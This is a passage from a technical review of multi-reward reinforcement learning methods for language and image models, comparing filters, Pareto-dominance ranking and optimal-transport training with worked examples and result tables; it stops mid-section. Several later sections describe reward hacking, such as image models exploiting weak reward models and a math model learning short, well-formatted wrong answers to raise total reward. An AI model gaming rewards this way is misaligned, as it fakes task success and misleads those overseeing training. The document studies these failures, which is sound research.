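
Fan and colleagues compare the harmonic mean with the full system, which scores better on six of the eight measures. A comparison with selection alone is fairer, assuming the harmonic-mean run didn't use the ordering either. The harmonic mean scores better than selection alone on five measures, including sentence accuracy in both languages. The margins are tiny, so the two methods are best regarded as tied. Changing one formula may therefore work about as well as sorting the images and discarding some.

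A drawback of the harmonic mean is that it is sensitive to the scale of each reward. With values like those on the English test, about 0.89 for text similarity and 0.27 for HPS, a small rise in HPS raises the harmonic mean about eleven times as much as an equal rise in text similarity. Part of the harmonic mean's effect may come from implicitly weighting HPS more heavily.

Another option is to keep both ends of the group but rank images by total score. Xue and colleagues had already tried this with a single reward. They trained on the eight best and eight worst images from pools of 16, 64 or 256. Larger pools made learning faster per update but required generating more images. In the six-image example, keeping the images with the two highest and two lowest equal-weight totals gives B, C, E and A, the same four that POCA keeps. The two rules would differ more often with three rewards and 16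 images. Fan and colleagues didn't compare POCA with this rule, so their gain over the weighted sum could come from dropping middling images in general, with Pareto dominance adding little.

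## Filtering conflicting answers and recovering them (GD²PO and GPDPO)

POCA keeps images with extreme trade-offs because few other images dominate them. Group-dynamic reward-decoupled policy optimization (GD²PO), a method for language models, discards such samples because their rewards disagree. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the method on GDPO, which normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. Group Pareto-dominance policy optimization (GPDPO), published four months later, keeps GD²PO's filter but also compares the discarded answers with the others in their group and learns from pairs in which one answer dominates the other.

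### Two rules for dropping an answer

As before, let $A_{i,k}$ be answer $i$'s normalized score on reward $k$, which is positive if the answer beats the group mean on that reward. GD²PO's sign filter keeps an answer only if no two of its scores have opposite signs. A score of zero doesn't conflict with either sign.

The cancellation filter is more lenient. It measures how much of an answer's signal survives when the program adds the rewards:

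$$c_i = \frac{\big|\sum_k w_k A_{i,k}\big|}{\sum_k |w_k A_{i,k}| + \epsilon}$$

This ratio is about 1 when all the rewards agree and close to 0 when they cancel. The filter keeps an answer if $c_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. At a threshold of 0.5, the rewards on one side must outweigh those on the other by three to one. Liu and colleagues used 0.8 in several of their main experiments, which raises the required ratio to nine to one and makes the cancellation filter behave much like the sign filter.

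For the six example images, both rules make the same choices at either threshold:

| Image | GDPO sum | Share surviving, $c_i$ | GD²PO | Parrot | POCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.02 | 0.01 | drops | keeps | keeps |
| B | +1.15 | 1.00 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| C | +0.53 | 0.27 | drops | keeps | keeps |
| D | +0.24 | 1.00 | keeps | drops | drops |
| E | −2.05 | 1.00 | keeps | drops | keeps |
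| F | +0.11 | 0.07 | drops | drops | drops |

GD²PO drops A and C, which Parrot keeps as non-dominated, because each is above average on one reward and below average on the other. The sign filter always drops a sample with the best score on one reward and the worst on another, for the same reason. It keeps a non-dominated sample only if the sample's scores are all above average or all below average.

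A good compromise can fall below both averages. Suppose a group contains only A, C and a new image that scores 0.6 for prompt match and 0.4 for beauty. No image dominates another, and the new image is the best compromise of the three. But the extreme scores of A and C raise the averages to 0.63 and 0.43, so the new image is slightly below both. The sign filter drops A and C and keeps only the new image, with a negative advantage.

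Liu and colleagues argue that conflicting rewards cancel in GDPO's sum and dilute the useful signal. But an answer whose rewards nearly cancel, such as A, already has almost no effect under GDPO, and dropping it leaves the sums for B, D and E unchanged. Among the six images, the filter changes the most by removing C, whose sum of 0.53 reflected a real preference for a beautiful image with a below-average prompt match. If the filter helps, it must be mainly by removing answers like C or by changing how much each prompt counts.

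### Giving less weight to prompts with many conflicts

GD²PO also multiplies each prompt's update by the fraction of answers it keeps. If it keeps $\kappa$ of $G$ answers, and $L_i$ is the clipped term for answer $i$, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\kappa}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} L_i\Big]$$

Liu and colleagues justify this with a simple model. Suppose each kept answer contributes a random amount to the update, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the others. Their sum divided by $G$ then has mean $\kappa\mu/G$ and variance $\kappa\sigma^2/G^2$. Dividing the size of the mean by the standard deviation gives

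$$\frac{|\text{mean}|}{\text{standard deviation}} = \sqrt{\kappa}\,\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}$$

An update from four answers is therefore twice as reliable as an update from one, so updates from prompts that keep more answers deserve more trust. The independence is only approximate because the program measures every answer in a group against the same mean. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore these correlations.

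By the same formula, filtering out half the answers lowers the reliability by 29% if $|\mu|/\sigma$ stays the same. To offset this loss, $|\mu|/\sigma$ must be 41% higher for the kept answers than for the whole group.

The multiplier $\kappa/G$ also doesn't follow from the formula. Multiplying an update by a constant scales its signal and noise equally, so it only changes how much the prompt counts relative to others. A prompt that keeps half its answers already contributes about half as much, because the program still divides by $G$, and the multiplier reduces this to about a quarter. If every kept answer were equally informative, the least noisy update would weight them equally, as the objective does without the multiplier.

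The multiplier also gives a prompt full weight when all its answers are correct, because their normalized correctness scores are zero and can't conflict with another reward. A secondary reward such as length then determines the ranking by itself, as it can under GDPO. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight correct answers, where the one with a length score 0.01 below the rest gets a summed score of −2.47. That is lower than the −1.87 a wrong answer gets in a group with four correct answers and four wrong ones. The paper's alternative keeps every answer but adjusts the secondary reward's scores so that they can't favor a less correct answer over a more correct one or, by default, separate answers that already have full marks for correctness.

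### Tool calling, helpfulness and safety

The tool-calling experiments used a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a length reward that favored longer reasoning, up to 512 words. A second set of experiments added a yes-or-no reward for the right format. Liu and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples with four answers per prompt, and tested on API-Bank, a collection of dialogues in which the model must choose the next tool call. They report the mean and standard deviation of five runs. The table gives the percentage of correct calls:

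| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, sign filter | GD²PO, cancellation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two rewards* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.46 ± 3.24 | 50.89 ± 6.37 | 52.96 ± 3.95 | 52.36 ± 3.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.24 ± 1.02 | 61.57 ± 1.96 | 62.88 ± 1.56 | 62.35 ± 1.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.05 ± 3.06 | 55.44 ± 2.01 | 58.79 ± 4.95 | 58.79 ± 5.05 |
| *Three rewards* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.77 ± 7.95 | 55.34 ± 2.63 | 54.47 ± 3.12 | 56.01 ± 2.24 |
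| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.37 ± 3.11 | 60.50 ± 3.11 | 60.80 ± 2.56 | 60.97 ± 1.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.92 ± 1.99 | 60.70 ± 2.01 | 61.37 ± 1.42 | 62.75 ± 2.95 |

The better filter leads the better baseline by 0.5 to 2.1 points in each row, but every lead is smaller than that filter's standard deviation, and with five runs per method, none exceeds 1.3 standard errors. No single row is convincing by itself. But the cancellation filter beat both baselines in all six rows, by about one point on average. That would be unlikely if it had no effect, so a small real gain is plausible.

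The sign filter did at least as well as the cancellation filter with two rewards but worse with three. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sign rule becomes too strict as rewards are added, because one slightly negative score is enough to discard an answer that does well on the other two.

Multiplying by the kept fraction added little. For the 3B model with two rewards, it raised accuracy from 62.51% to 62.88% with the sign filter and from 62.21% to 62.78% with the cancellation filter at a threshold of 0.5.

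Liu and colleagues also tested whether conflicting answers are worse training data. They ranked the answers to each prompt by $c_i$ and trained the 3B model on only the top half or only the bottom half. Accuracy was 61.84% with the more consistent half and 60.67% with the less consistent half, compared with 61.57% for GDPO on all answers. The order supports the filter, but the gap is small compared with the usual spread between runs. The less consistent half probably also contained many answers without a conflict, since conflicts became rare for some models as training went on.

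In the helpfulness and safety experiments, two learned reward models scored answers on usefulness and harmlessness. Liu and colleagues trained on about 51,000 general instructions and tested on three sets of prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 5.703 for the sign filter, 5.667 for the cancellation filter, 5.600 for GDPO and 5.425 for GRPO. With Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 5.808, 5.779, 5.760 and 5.756, in the same order. The sign filter beat GDPO on both rewards on all three prompt sets for both models. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between runs, and they used the same reward models for training and testing, so the test can't detect reward hacking.

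The threshold experiment on this task is more persuasive than the individual gaps. As Liu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 in four steps, the average score rose each time, from 5.585 to 5.667. The sign filter, the strictest version, scored highest. At a threshold of 0.2, GD²PO was slightly worse than GDPO. Liu and colleagues say these runs used a 3B model, but the scores at 0.8 are identical to those in their 7B results.

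The sign filter helped much less with larger groups. With eight answers per prompt instead of four, GDPO rose from 5.600 to 5.698 and the filter from 5.703 to 5.722, so the filter's lead shrank from 0.103 to 0.024. The filter with four answers did about as well as GDPO with eight, which could be useful because generating answers takes a lot of compute. But the smaller lead suggests that filtering helps little once the group is large enough.

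### Results from other groups

Liu and colleagues' length reward favored longer reasoning, which needn't make tool calls less accurate. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the sign filter on mathematics with a length reward that opposed correctness. Answers of up to 1,024 tokens earned the full length reward, which then fell to zero at 2,048. They trained each method three times, using a 7-billion-parameter model and four answers per prompt. GD²PO's mean correctness score was 0.430 ± 0.007, compared with 0.448 ± 0.005 for GDPO, a gap of more than three standard errors. On four mathematics benchmarks, GD²PO averaged 39.5% over two of its runs, while GDPO averaged 42.6% over three.

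This could happen because the filter drops any answer that is above average on one reward and below average on the other. In the earlier group of 16 answers, the only correct one is too long, so it is above average on correctness but below average on length, and the filter drops it. The filter also drops the eight short wrong answers, which are above average on length but below average on correctness. Only the seven long wrong answers remain, all with negative advantages, so the policy learns nothing from its one success. GDPO, by contrast, gives that success the strongest signal in the group. Hard problems often need long answers, so the filter discards successes on the problems where they are most valuable.

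Rewards can also disagree without any trade-off between them. In *AnchorCredit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a product's packaged weight, its dimensions and whether it folds, with one reward for each. An answer may get the weight right and the foldability wrong just because the model made one mistake. If the three rewards were unrelated and each split the group evenly, the sign filter would drop three quarters of the answers.

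In that experiment, an adapted version of GD²PO did worse than GDPO on all three predictions. Its errors were 27.4% for weight and 21.7% for dimensions, compared with 26.2% and 20.5% for GDPO. Its F1 score for foldability, which combines precision and recall, was 78.2%, compared with 88.3% for GDPO. Li and colleagues used one training run per method here, so the small differences in error may be chance. The ten-point gap in F1 is less likely to be chance, because GRPO's F1 changed by less than half a point when they averaged three runs instead of using one.

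### What the dropped answers contain

*GPDPO* makes two objections to the sign filter. One is that its decision about an answer depends on the rest of the group. An answer beats the group mean on a reward if the sum of its differences from all the answers is positive:

$$\operatorname{sign}(A_{i,k}) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_{i,k} - r_{j,k})\Big)$$

For example, with all six images in the group, image D is above average for prompt match and exactly average for beauty, so the filter keeps it. Without image A, the averages change to 0.48 for prompt match and 0.58 for beauty. D's beauty score of 0.5 is now below average, so the filter drops it.

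The GPDPO paper measures how often this happens, using Qwen3-1.7B models taken partway through GD²PO training. The models generated four answers to each of 128 prompts. Another 60 answers were then added to each group, and this step was repeated with different additions. Going from 4 to 64 answers changed 16.2% of the filter's decisions with two rewards and 27.1% with three. Replacing the other three answers in a group of four changed 9.2% and 15.9%, respectively. Even in groups of 64, replacing the other answers changed 5% to 6% of decisions.

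Every method that uses a group mean has some of this sensitivity, but the sign filter makes the change abrupt. Removing A raises D's sum from 0.24 to 0.35 under GDPO, but cuts it from 0.24 to zero under the sign filter.

The other objection is that the filter wastes useful answers. Over 200 training steps, it dropped 35,937 answers (about 9% of those generated) when training used two rewards and 58,689 (about 14%) when it used three. Of the dropped answers, 23.2% and 27.3%, respectively, contained exactly the reference tool calls. In the two-reward case, the filter dropped these answers only because their reasoning was shorter than average.

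GPDPO's developers also compared each dropped answer with the other three in its group. With two rewards, 88.4% of the dropped answers dominated another answer or were dominated by one, and with three rewards 86.7% were in such a relation:

| Relation to the other three answers | Two rewards | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Dominates at least one, dominated by none | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Dominates at least one, dominated by at least one | 31.0% | 27.5% |
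| Dominated by at least one, dominates none | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| No dominance either way | 11.6% | 13.3% |

These percentages would be high even by chance. With two unrelated rewards and no ties, about 70% of the conflicting answers in a group of four would have such a relation. Ties make dominance even more common, and tool-calling rewards produce many ties. The percentages measure how often comparisons are available, not how much a model can learn from them. The matches with the reference calls are better evidence that filtering is wasteful.

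### Learning from dominance pairs

Like GD²PO, GPDPO applies the sign filter and updates the policy on the kept answers. It then lists every pair of answers in the group where one dominates the other and the filter dropped at least one. An extra loss on these pairs raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

This loss adapts DPO, which compares how far training has moved each answer's probability from a reference policy. GPDPO uses the policy that drew the current batch as the reference, so it needs no additional network and can reuse stored probabilities. It also divides by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$:

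$$u_\theta(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

For a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\tilde u_\theta(y^+) - \tilde u_\theta(y^-)]\big)$$

The tilde means that $u_\theta$ is held constant for any answer the filter kept. If the filter dropped only one answer in a pair, $\ell_{\mathrm{pair}}$ changes $u_\theta$ for that answer and uses the kept one as a fixed reference. If the filter dropped both, the loss changes $u_\theta$ for both. The total loss is GD²PO's loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of $\ell_{\mathrm{pair}}$ over all pairs in the batch. Both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1.

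At the start of each step, the current policy is the one that drew the answers, so every $u_\theta$ is zero. The derivative of the loss then gives each pair the same strength, $\beta/2$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that strength hardly changes during the few updates before the reference moves again. Let $W_i$ be the number of answers that dropped answer $i$ dominates, $D_i$ the number that dominate it, and $N$ the number of pairs in the batch. Adding up the pairs gives

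$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i\ \text{dropped}} (W_i - D_i)\,\nabla_\theta u_\theta(y_i)$$

GPDPO therefore acts almost as if it gave each dropped answer a small advantage proportional to its wins minus its losses.

For the six images, the recovered pairs are C over E, C over F, and F over E. GPDPO leaves out the other three dominance pairs because they involve only kept images. C has two wins and no losses, so it becomes more likely. F's one win and one loss cancel. E loses twice but receives no extra push because the filter kept it. A is in no dominance pair, so it remains unused. GPDPO therefore restores C, the largest loss from filtering, and leaves A and F with no net push. This is similar to GDPO, which gave A and F sums close to zero.

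However, the recovered signal is very weak. Training averaged about 263 pairs per step, and the main loss averages over mini-batches of 512 answers. By a rough calculation from these figures, one pair pushes a dropped answer about 1% as hard as the main loss pushes a kept answer with an advantage of 1. Such a small effect could still build up over 200 steps, but its size makes it harder to attribute large differences between single training runs to the pairs.

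### Accuracy and ablations

GPDPO's developers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on nearly the same tool-calling data and rewards as Liu and colleagues, again with four answers per prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct calls on API-Bank:

| Method | 1.7B, two rewards | 1.7B, three rewards | 4B, two rewards | 4B, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.47 | 59.80 | 64.82 | 64.15 |
| GDPO | 60.97 | 61.14 | 65.49 | 62.31 |
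| GD²PO | 62.48 | 62.48 | 64.66 | 63.32 |
| GPDPO | 64.99 | 63.32 | 66.00 | 65.33 |

GPDPO beat the next-best method in all four settings, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. But each score comes from a single evaluation of one selected run. The test has 597 questions, so the largest lead, 64.99% against 62.48%, is 15 questions, and the smallest is three. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the same benchmark, GD²PO's standard deviation over five runs ranged from 1.4 to 5.1 points, so a 2.5-point difference between two single runs could easily arise by chance.

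The table is also an independent test of GD²PO, which beat both GRPO and GDPO on the smaller model but scored below GRPO in both settings on the larger one.

GPDPO had a clearer lead in the training rewards than on the test questions. For the 1.7B model with three rewards, its correctness reward, on a scale from −3 to 3, averaged 1.63 over the last 50 steps, compared with 1.40 for GD²PO and 1.42 for GRPO. Its format and length rewards were also higher than GD²PO's. On the test questions, GPDPO led GD²PO by less than one point in the same setting. The training curves also come from single runs.

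The ablations changed one part of GPDPO at a time, using the 1.7B model and two rewards:

| Version | Correct calls |
|---|---|
| GD²PO, no pairs | 62.48% |
| Pairs ordered by summed reward | 61.81% |
| Fixed reference policy | 62.81% |
| Only pairs where the winner is strictly better on both rewards | 63.48% |
| Dominance used to adjust advantages | 63.82% |
| Full GPDPO | 64.99% |

The version with summed rewards is the most relevant to Pareto dominance. It orders two answers by their total reward, so it can also use pairs in which each answer is better on one reward. For the six images, an equal-weight sum would add eight pairs to the three from dominance, and most of the new pairs involving A would make it less likely. This version answered 19 fewer questions correctly than full GPDPO and four fewer than GD²PO without any pairs. However, the two versions train on different numbers of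 pairs. If repeated runs with matched numbers confirmed the result, it would be direct evidence that dominance picks better pairs than a weighted sum.

The comparison with adjusted advantages is harder to interpret. The pair loss acts almost like a small advantage, so the gap between 63.82% and 64.99% may reflect chance or the strength of the signal. The fixed-reference version also differed in more than its reference. It used a $\beta$ of 32 to match the initial strength of each pair, which makes the loss fade quickly once the better answer is slightly ahead.

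Requiring a strict improvement on both rewards removes most of the pairs, because 88% of the recovered pairs in the full GPDPO run had a tie on one reward. The winner was more correct in only 44% of the recovered pairs. In the other 56%, the two answers were equally correct and the winner had longer reasoning. These pairs taught the model to satisfy the length reward, which every method in these experiments already satisfied almost completely on the test questions.

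With the pair loss strength $\lambda$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, accuracy was 63.82%, 64.99%, 64.66% and 63.15%, respectively. All four runs beat GD²PO's 62.48%, which supports a modest benefit across these settings. But all four were compared with the same single GD²PO run, so if that run scored low by chance, they would all look like improvements.

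## Keeping every sample (PRPO and optimal transport)

GPDPO recovers a weak signal from answers that a filter has dropped. Two other methods from 2026 use dominance without such a filter. Pareto ranking policy optimization (PRPO) gives every sample an advantage based on its layer in the non-dominated sorting. Pareto-guided optimal transport (PG-OT), for image models, uses the non-dominated images as targets and pulls dominated images towards them. It is meant to remedy reward hacking, which using several rewards doesn't prevent and can even cause.

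### From layers to advantages

PRPO is the second stage of ParetoPO, a training method for language models that call tools. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, sort each prompt's samples into layers, with the non-dominated set first. If there are $N$ layers and sample $i$ is in layer $\ell_i$, its advantage is

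$$A_i = (N - \ell_i + 1) + \beta\,\big(\hat s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The first part is one point higher for each better layer. The second part separates samples within a layer by their weighted sums. The lowest sum in the layer gives $\hat s_i = 0$, the highest gives 1, and the rest are scaled linearly between them. If all the sums in a layer are equal, or the layer has only one sample, $\hat s_i$ is one half and the second part is zero. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so the second part never exceeds a quarter of a point in either direction and no sample can outscore one in a better layer.

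For the six images with equal weights, this gives:

| Image | Layer | Equal-weight score | PRPO advantage | PRPO, normalized | GRPO on the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.500 | 2.75 | +0.52 | −0.23 |
| B | 1 | 0.650 | 3.25 | +1.17 | +1.13 |
| C | 1 | 0.600 | 3.08 | +0.95 | +0.68 |
| D | 2 | 0.550 | 2.00 | −0.45 | +0.23 |
| E | 3 | 0.300 | 1.00 | −1.75 | −2.03 |
| F | 2 | 0.550 | 2.00 | −0.45 | +0.23 |

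The formula's values are never below 0.75, so on their own they would make even sample E more likely. Li and colleagues write only that they update the policy with GRPO using these values. The fifth column assumes that GRPO then normalizes them within the group, as it does with ordinary rewards.

PRPO reverses the sign for half of the images, making A more likely and D and F less likely. Keeping every sample can therefore be harsher than discarding some, since POCA leaves D out of the update, while PRPO makes D less likely even though it is at or above the group average on both rewards.

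The weights can also matter more than the small value of $\beta$ suggests. If no sample in a group dominates another, there is only one layer, and normalization cancels $\beta$. PRPO then gives the same advantages as GRPO on the weighted sum.

Li and colleagues give a proof that this stage converges to a policy that no small change can improve on all rewards. The proof relies on a lemma that a change which lowers no reward can't lower the average advantage in a group. The lemma fails in a simple case. Suppose the policy draws two images per prompt, each of them B with probability $p$ and E otherwise. A mixed pair has advantages of 2 and 1, while two identical images get 1 each, so the expected average is $1 + p(1-p)$. Once $p$ exceeds one half, drawing B more often raises both rewards but lowers this average, because an image's rank depends only on how it compares with the others in its group.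 The actual update still favors B, since it multiplies each image's gradient by that image's own advantage. But the proof doesn't hold without the lemma, so the evidence for PRPO comes from its experiments.

### Accuracy with fewer tool calls

The experiments used a Python interpreter for mathematics and a search engine for factual questions. One reward was for a correct answer. The other was for efficient tool use:

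$$r_{\mathrm{tool}} = \exp(-0.7\,|n - n^*|)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tool calls in an answer and $n^*$ is the fewest calls in any correct answer to that problem so far. One extra call halves this reward. Too few calls also reduce it, which discourages guessing on problems that need a tool.

With these rewards, dominance and the weighted sum often agree. Suppose $n^*$ is 1 and a group has four answers: right with one call, wrong with one call, right with three calls, and wrong with three calls. The first answer is in the first layer, the second and third are in the second layer, and the fourth is in the third layer. With Li and colleagues' weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for efficiency, PRPO gives the four answers, in that order, +1, −0.25, +0.25 and −1 relative to the group mean. The weighted sum gives them +0.45, −0.15, +0.15 and −0.45, which is the same ranking in similar proportions.

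Before using PRPO, ParetoPO trains for one epoch on the weighted sum of rewards multiplied by a factor. The factor rises when the policy's validation results enlarge the region of outcomes that its best results dominate. The published algorithm applies the same factor to every sample in a step, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel it.

Li and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and trained two sizes of model for each kind of task. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average number of tool calls:

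| Method | MATH500, 1.5B | MATH500, 7B | Natural Questions, 3B | HotpotQA, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy only | 77.8% / 2.1 | 82.2% / 2.2 | 40.4% / 1.4 | 31.2% / 1.8 |
| OTC-GRPO | 74.0% / 1.3 | 81.0% / 1.5 | 44.4% / 1.0 | 36.5% / 1.4 |
| MO-GRPO | 71.2% / 2.0 | 80.8% / 1.9 | 41.2% / 1.8 | 32.0% / 1.9 |
| ParetoPO | 80.0% / 0.9 | 84.6% / 1.2 | 48.0% / 0.9 | 42.2% / 1.2 |

OTC-GRPO is an earlier method that also rewards making fewer tool calls. Across seven test sets and two model sizes, ParetoPO had the highest accuracy in 13 of 14 comparisons and tied for the highest in the other. Among the methods that use tools, it made the fewest calls, or tied for the fewest, in 12 comparisons. Some of the accuracy leads are tiny. On AMC 2023, ParetoPO's lead with the smaller model is one question out of 40, yet Li and colleagues mark it as statistically significant.

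The ablations are a better test of the ranking itself. Replacing PRPO's advantages with GRPO's lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 77.0% on MATH500 (a difference of 15 questions out of 500) and from 48.0% to 46.9% on Natural Questions, with slightly more tool calls on both. Accuracy fell on both test sets, so the ranking probably helps a little. But the version without it still beat OTC-GRPO by 2.5 points or more on both, so much of ParetoPO's lead over that baseline has other causes. Replacing the factor in the first stage with fixed weights made less difference, lowering accuracy to 79.1% and 47.3%.

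PRPO still depends on a sensible choice of weights. Four of the five settings that Li and colleagues tried gave between 78.2% and 80.0% accuracy on MATH500. In the fifth, which gave correctness a weight of only 0.2, accuracy fell to 71.5% and the average number of calls fell to 0.6.

### Drawing images towards a front

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one set of points onto another at the lowest total cost, given the cost of moving each point to each destination. Gaspard Monge posed it in 1781 for moving earth from excavations to embankments. In PG-OT, the points are reward vectors, and the cost of moving one to another is the squared distance between them.

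Ba and colleagues begin by generating 50 images for each prompt with the untrained model. The reward vectors of the non-dominated images form the front for that prompt. During training, the program scores a new batch of $n$ images and compares them with the $q$ points on the stored front. It then looks for the plan $\gamma$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{m=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \gamma_{mj}\,\lVert R(x_m) - f_j \rVert^2$$

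where $R(x_m)$ is the reward vector of image $m$, $f_j$ is point $j$ on the front, and $\gamma_{mj}$ is the share of image $m$ that goes to point $j$. Every image must send out $1/n$ in total and every point must receive $1/q$. An extra term spreads the shares slightly, which makes the plan quick to compute. The minimum cost is the training loss, so reducing it moves the images' scores towards the front.

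Suppose the stored front consists of A, B and C, and a new batch contains images with the scores of D, E and F. The plan with the smallest total squared distance, 0.43, pairs D with B, F with C and E with A. Moving D to B and F to C improves those images. Moving E to A would improve its prompt match but lower its beauty from 0.3 to 0.1. E is closer to B than to A, but D is much closer to B than E is, and some image has to be paired with A.

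This may be why Ba and colleagues' formula includes an image only if every point on the front dominates it. Then no target can be worse than the image on any reward. But none of the six images meets this condition, because A dominates none of them. The published algorithm describes the condition more loosely, as images dominated by the front, which could allow the match between E and A.

Later in training, the method stops using the stored front and takes its targets from the current batch. Each image moves only towards the images that dominate it. D's target is B, F's is C, and E moves towards the average of B, C, D and F. A, B and C have no targets, so they affect the update only as targets for other images. This is the reverse of Parrot, which learns only from A, B and C. As the policy improves, its best images become better targets, which extends the front beyond what the untrained model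 could produce.

PG-OT's reward models are neural networks, so it can calculate how a small change to the image would change each score. Instead of using the policy gradient, it passes this information back through the last two denoising steps to the image model's parameters. This rules out rewards that don't provide a gradient, such as unit tests, and may make reward hacking easier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, note that reinforcement learning is less prone to over-optimizing a reward than other ways of training on it, but needs more samples.

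### Joint gains and joint losses

Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which makes an image in four denoising steps, on 5,000 prompts. They used four reward models, of which CLIP and ICT measure how well an image matches its text, and HPS and HP model human preference.

They report two metrics besides the usual win rates. The joint domination rate is the share of images that beat the starting model's image for the same prompt on every reward. The joint collapse rate is the share that lose on every reward. For two equally good models and four unrelated rewards, each would be about 6%. On PartiPrompts, the results were:

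| Method | Wins on ICT / HP / CLIP / HPS | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP as only reward | 52.5% / 90.3% / 44.3% / 57.3% | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 50.8% / 56.4% / 46.5% / 86.0% | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Separate target for each reward | 49.5% / 57.2% / 46.6% / 61.2% | 28.3% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| PG-OT | 56.4% / 85.2% / 43.6% / 61.7% | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

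PG-OT had the best joint results, but its images lost to the starting model's on CLIP more often than they won, even though its average CLIP score rose from 0.337 to 0.353. The joint metrics are meant to expose cases like this. The column for ICT and HP favors PG-OT because those were the two rewards it was still training on at the end.

In a human study, raters preferred PG-OT's images to the starting model's in 76.3% of comparisons, to the weighted sum's in 79.6%, and to those of the model trained on HP alone in 61.3%. Ba and colleagues say the study used 300 prompts, but every reported percentage matches a whole number of votes out of 93. If each comparison had only 93 votes, PG-OT's lead over the model trained on HP alone would be a little over two standard errors.

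The extra computation was small. Generating the stored fronts took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer than with a weighted sum.

### Different ceilings and weak reward models

Zhang and colleagues describe two signs of reward hacking in image models. Images become less faithful, and scores fall on rewards that weren't used in training. Ba and colleagues saw the second sign when they trained on CLIP alone. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

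Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to the use of one target for all prompts. Earlier methods minimize $C - \sum_k w_k R_k$, where $C$ is the highest total an image could reach. But some prompts allow higher scores than others, which Ba and colleagues confirmed by scoring 50 images for each of 20 prompts. On a prompt with a low ceiling, the policy may already produce the best acceptable image while the total is still below $C$. It can then reduce the loss further only by exploiting errors in the reward models.

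This explanation needs a correction, because $C$ is a constant and doesn't affect the gradient, even if it differs for each prompt. A weighted sum always rewards a higher score, whereas the gradient of a squared distance shrinks to zero at the target. PG-OT's front therefore gives each prompt its own stopping point.

The experiments only partly support this idea. One baseline also had its own targets for each prompt, but aimed separately for the highest value of each reward. It did no better than the weighted sum on ICT and HP together, and worse on all four rewards. The separate targets may be impossible to reach together, which could explain this result. For the six images, the targets would be 0.9 for prompt match and 0.8 for beauty. No image reaches both, so training would never stop pushing the model toward them. Points on a front don't have this problem, because at least one image has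 reached each of them.

The other cause they identify is weak reward models. In their test of how well reward models predict human choices, ICT and HP were both right about 88% of the time, HPS was right 72.9% of the time, and CLIP did worst. A policy can raise a weak model's score through features that people don't value. HPS led to oversaturated images with vertical stripes, and CLIP to pixelated textures.

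Every 100 steps, GPT-4o therefore inspected the images for signs of this damage. If it found any, the system removed the reward that seemed responsible and returned to an earlier version of the policy. The system removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, and at step 800 it switched to targets from the current batch. In a separate test on 200 images, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time.

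With stored fronts alone, 7.4% of images beat the starting model on all four rewards and 7.2% lost on all four. Adding the inspections, which removed the weak rewards, changed these figures to 14.9% and 4.3%. Training on fewer rewards doubled the share of images that improved on all four, including the two that training no longer used. Stored fronts alone hadn't stopped HPS and CLIP from damaging the images. However, ICT, HP and one of the two datasets used to rank the reward models all come from earlier work by Ba and colleagues.

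### Hacking with accurate rewards

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking that better reward models wouldn't prevent, because it requires no error in any reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, using equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and staying within a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

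The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Such an answer earns two of the three rewards, while a correct answer that breaks both other rules earns only one. As these wrong answers fill the groups, the policy has few correct ones to learn from. By the end of training, average accuracy on three benchmarks had dropped from 55.9% to 37.5%, and the share of answers in the right format had risen from 25.6% to 94.4%.

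Yuan and colleagues' remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weights during training. Each weight is proportional to the product of three factors. They grow when a reward's average is below the others, when its scores vary widely and when it has stopped improving. Average accuracy in percent was:

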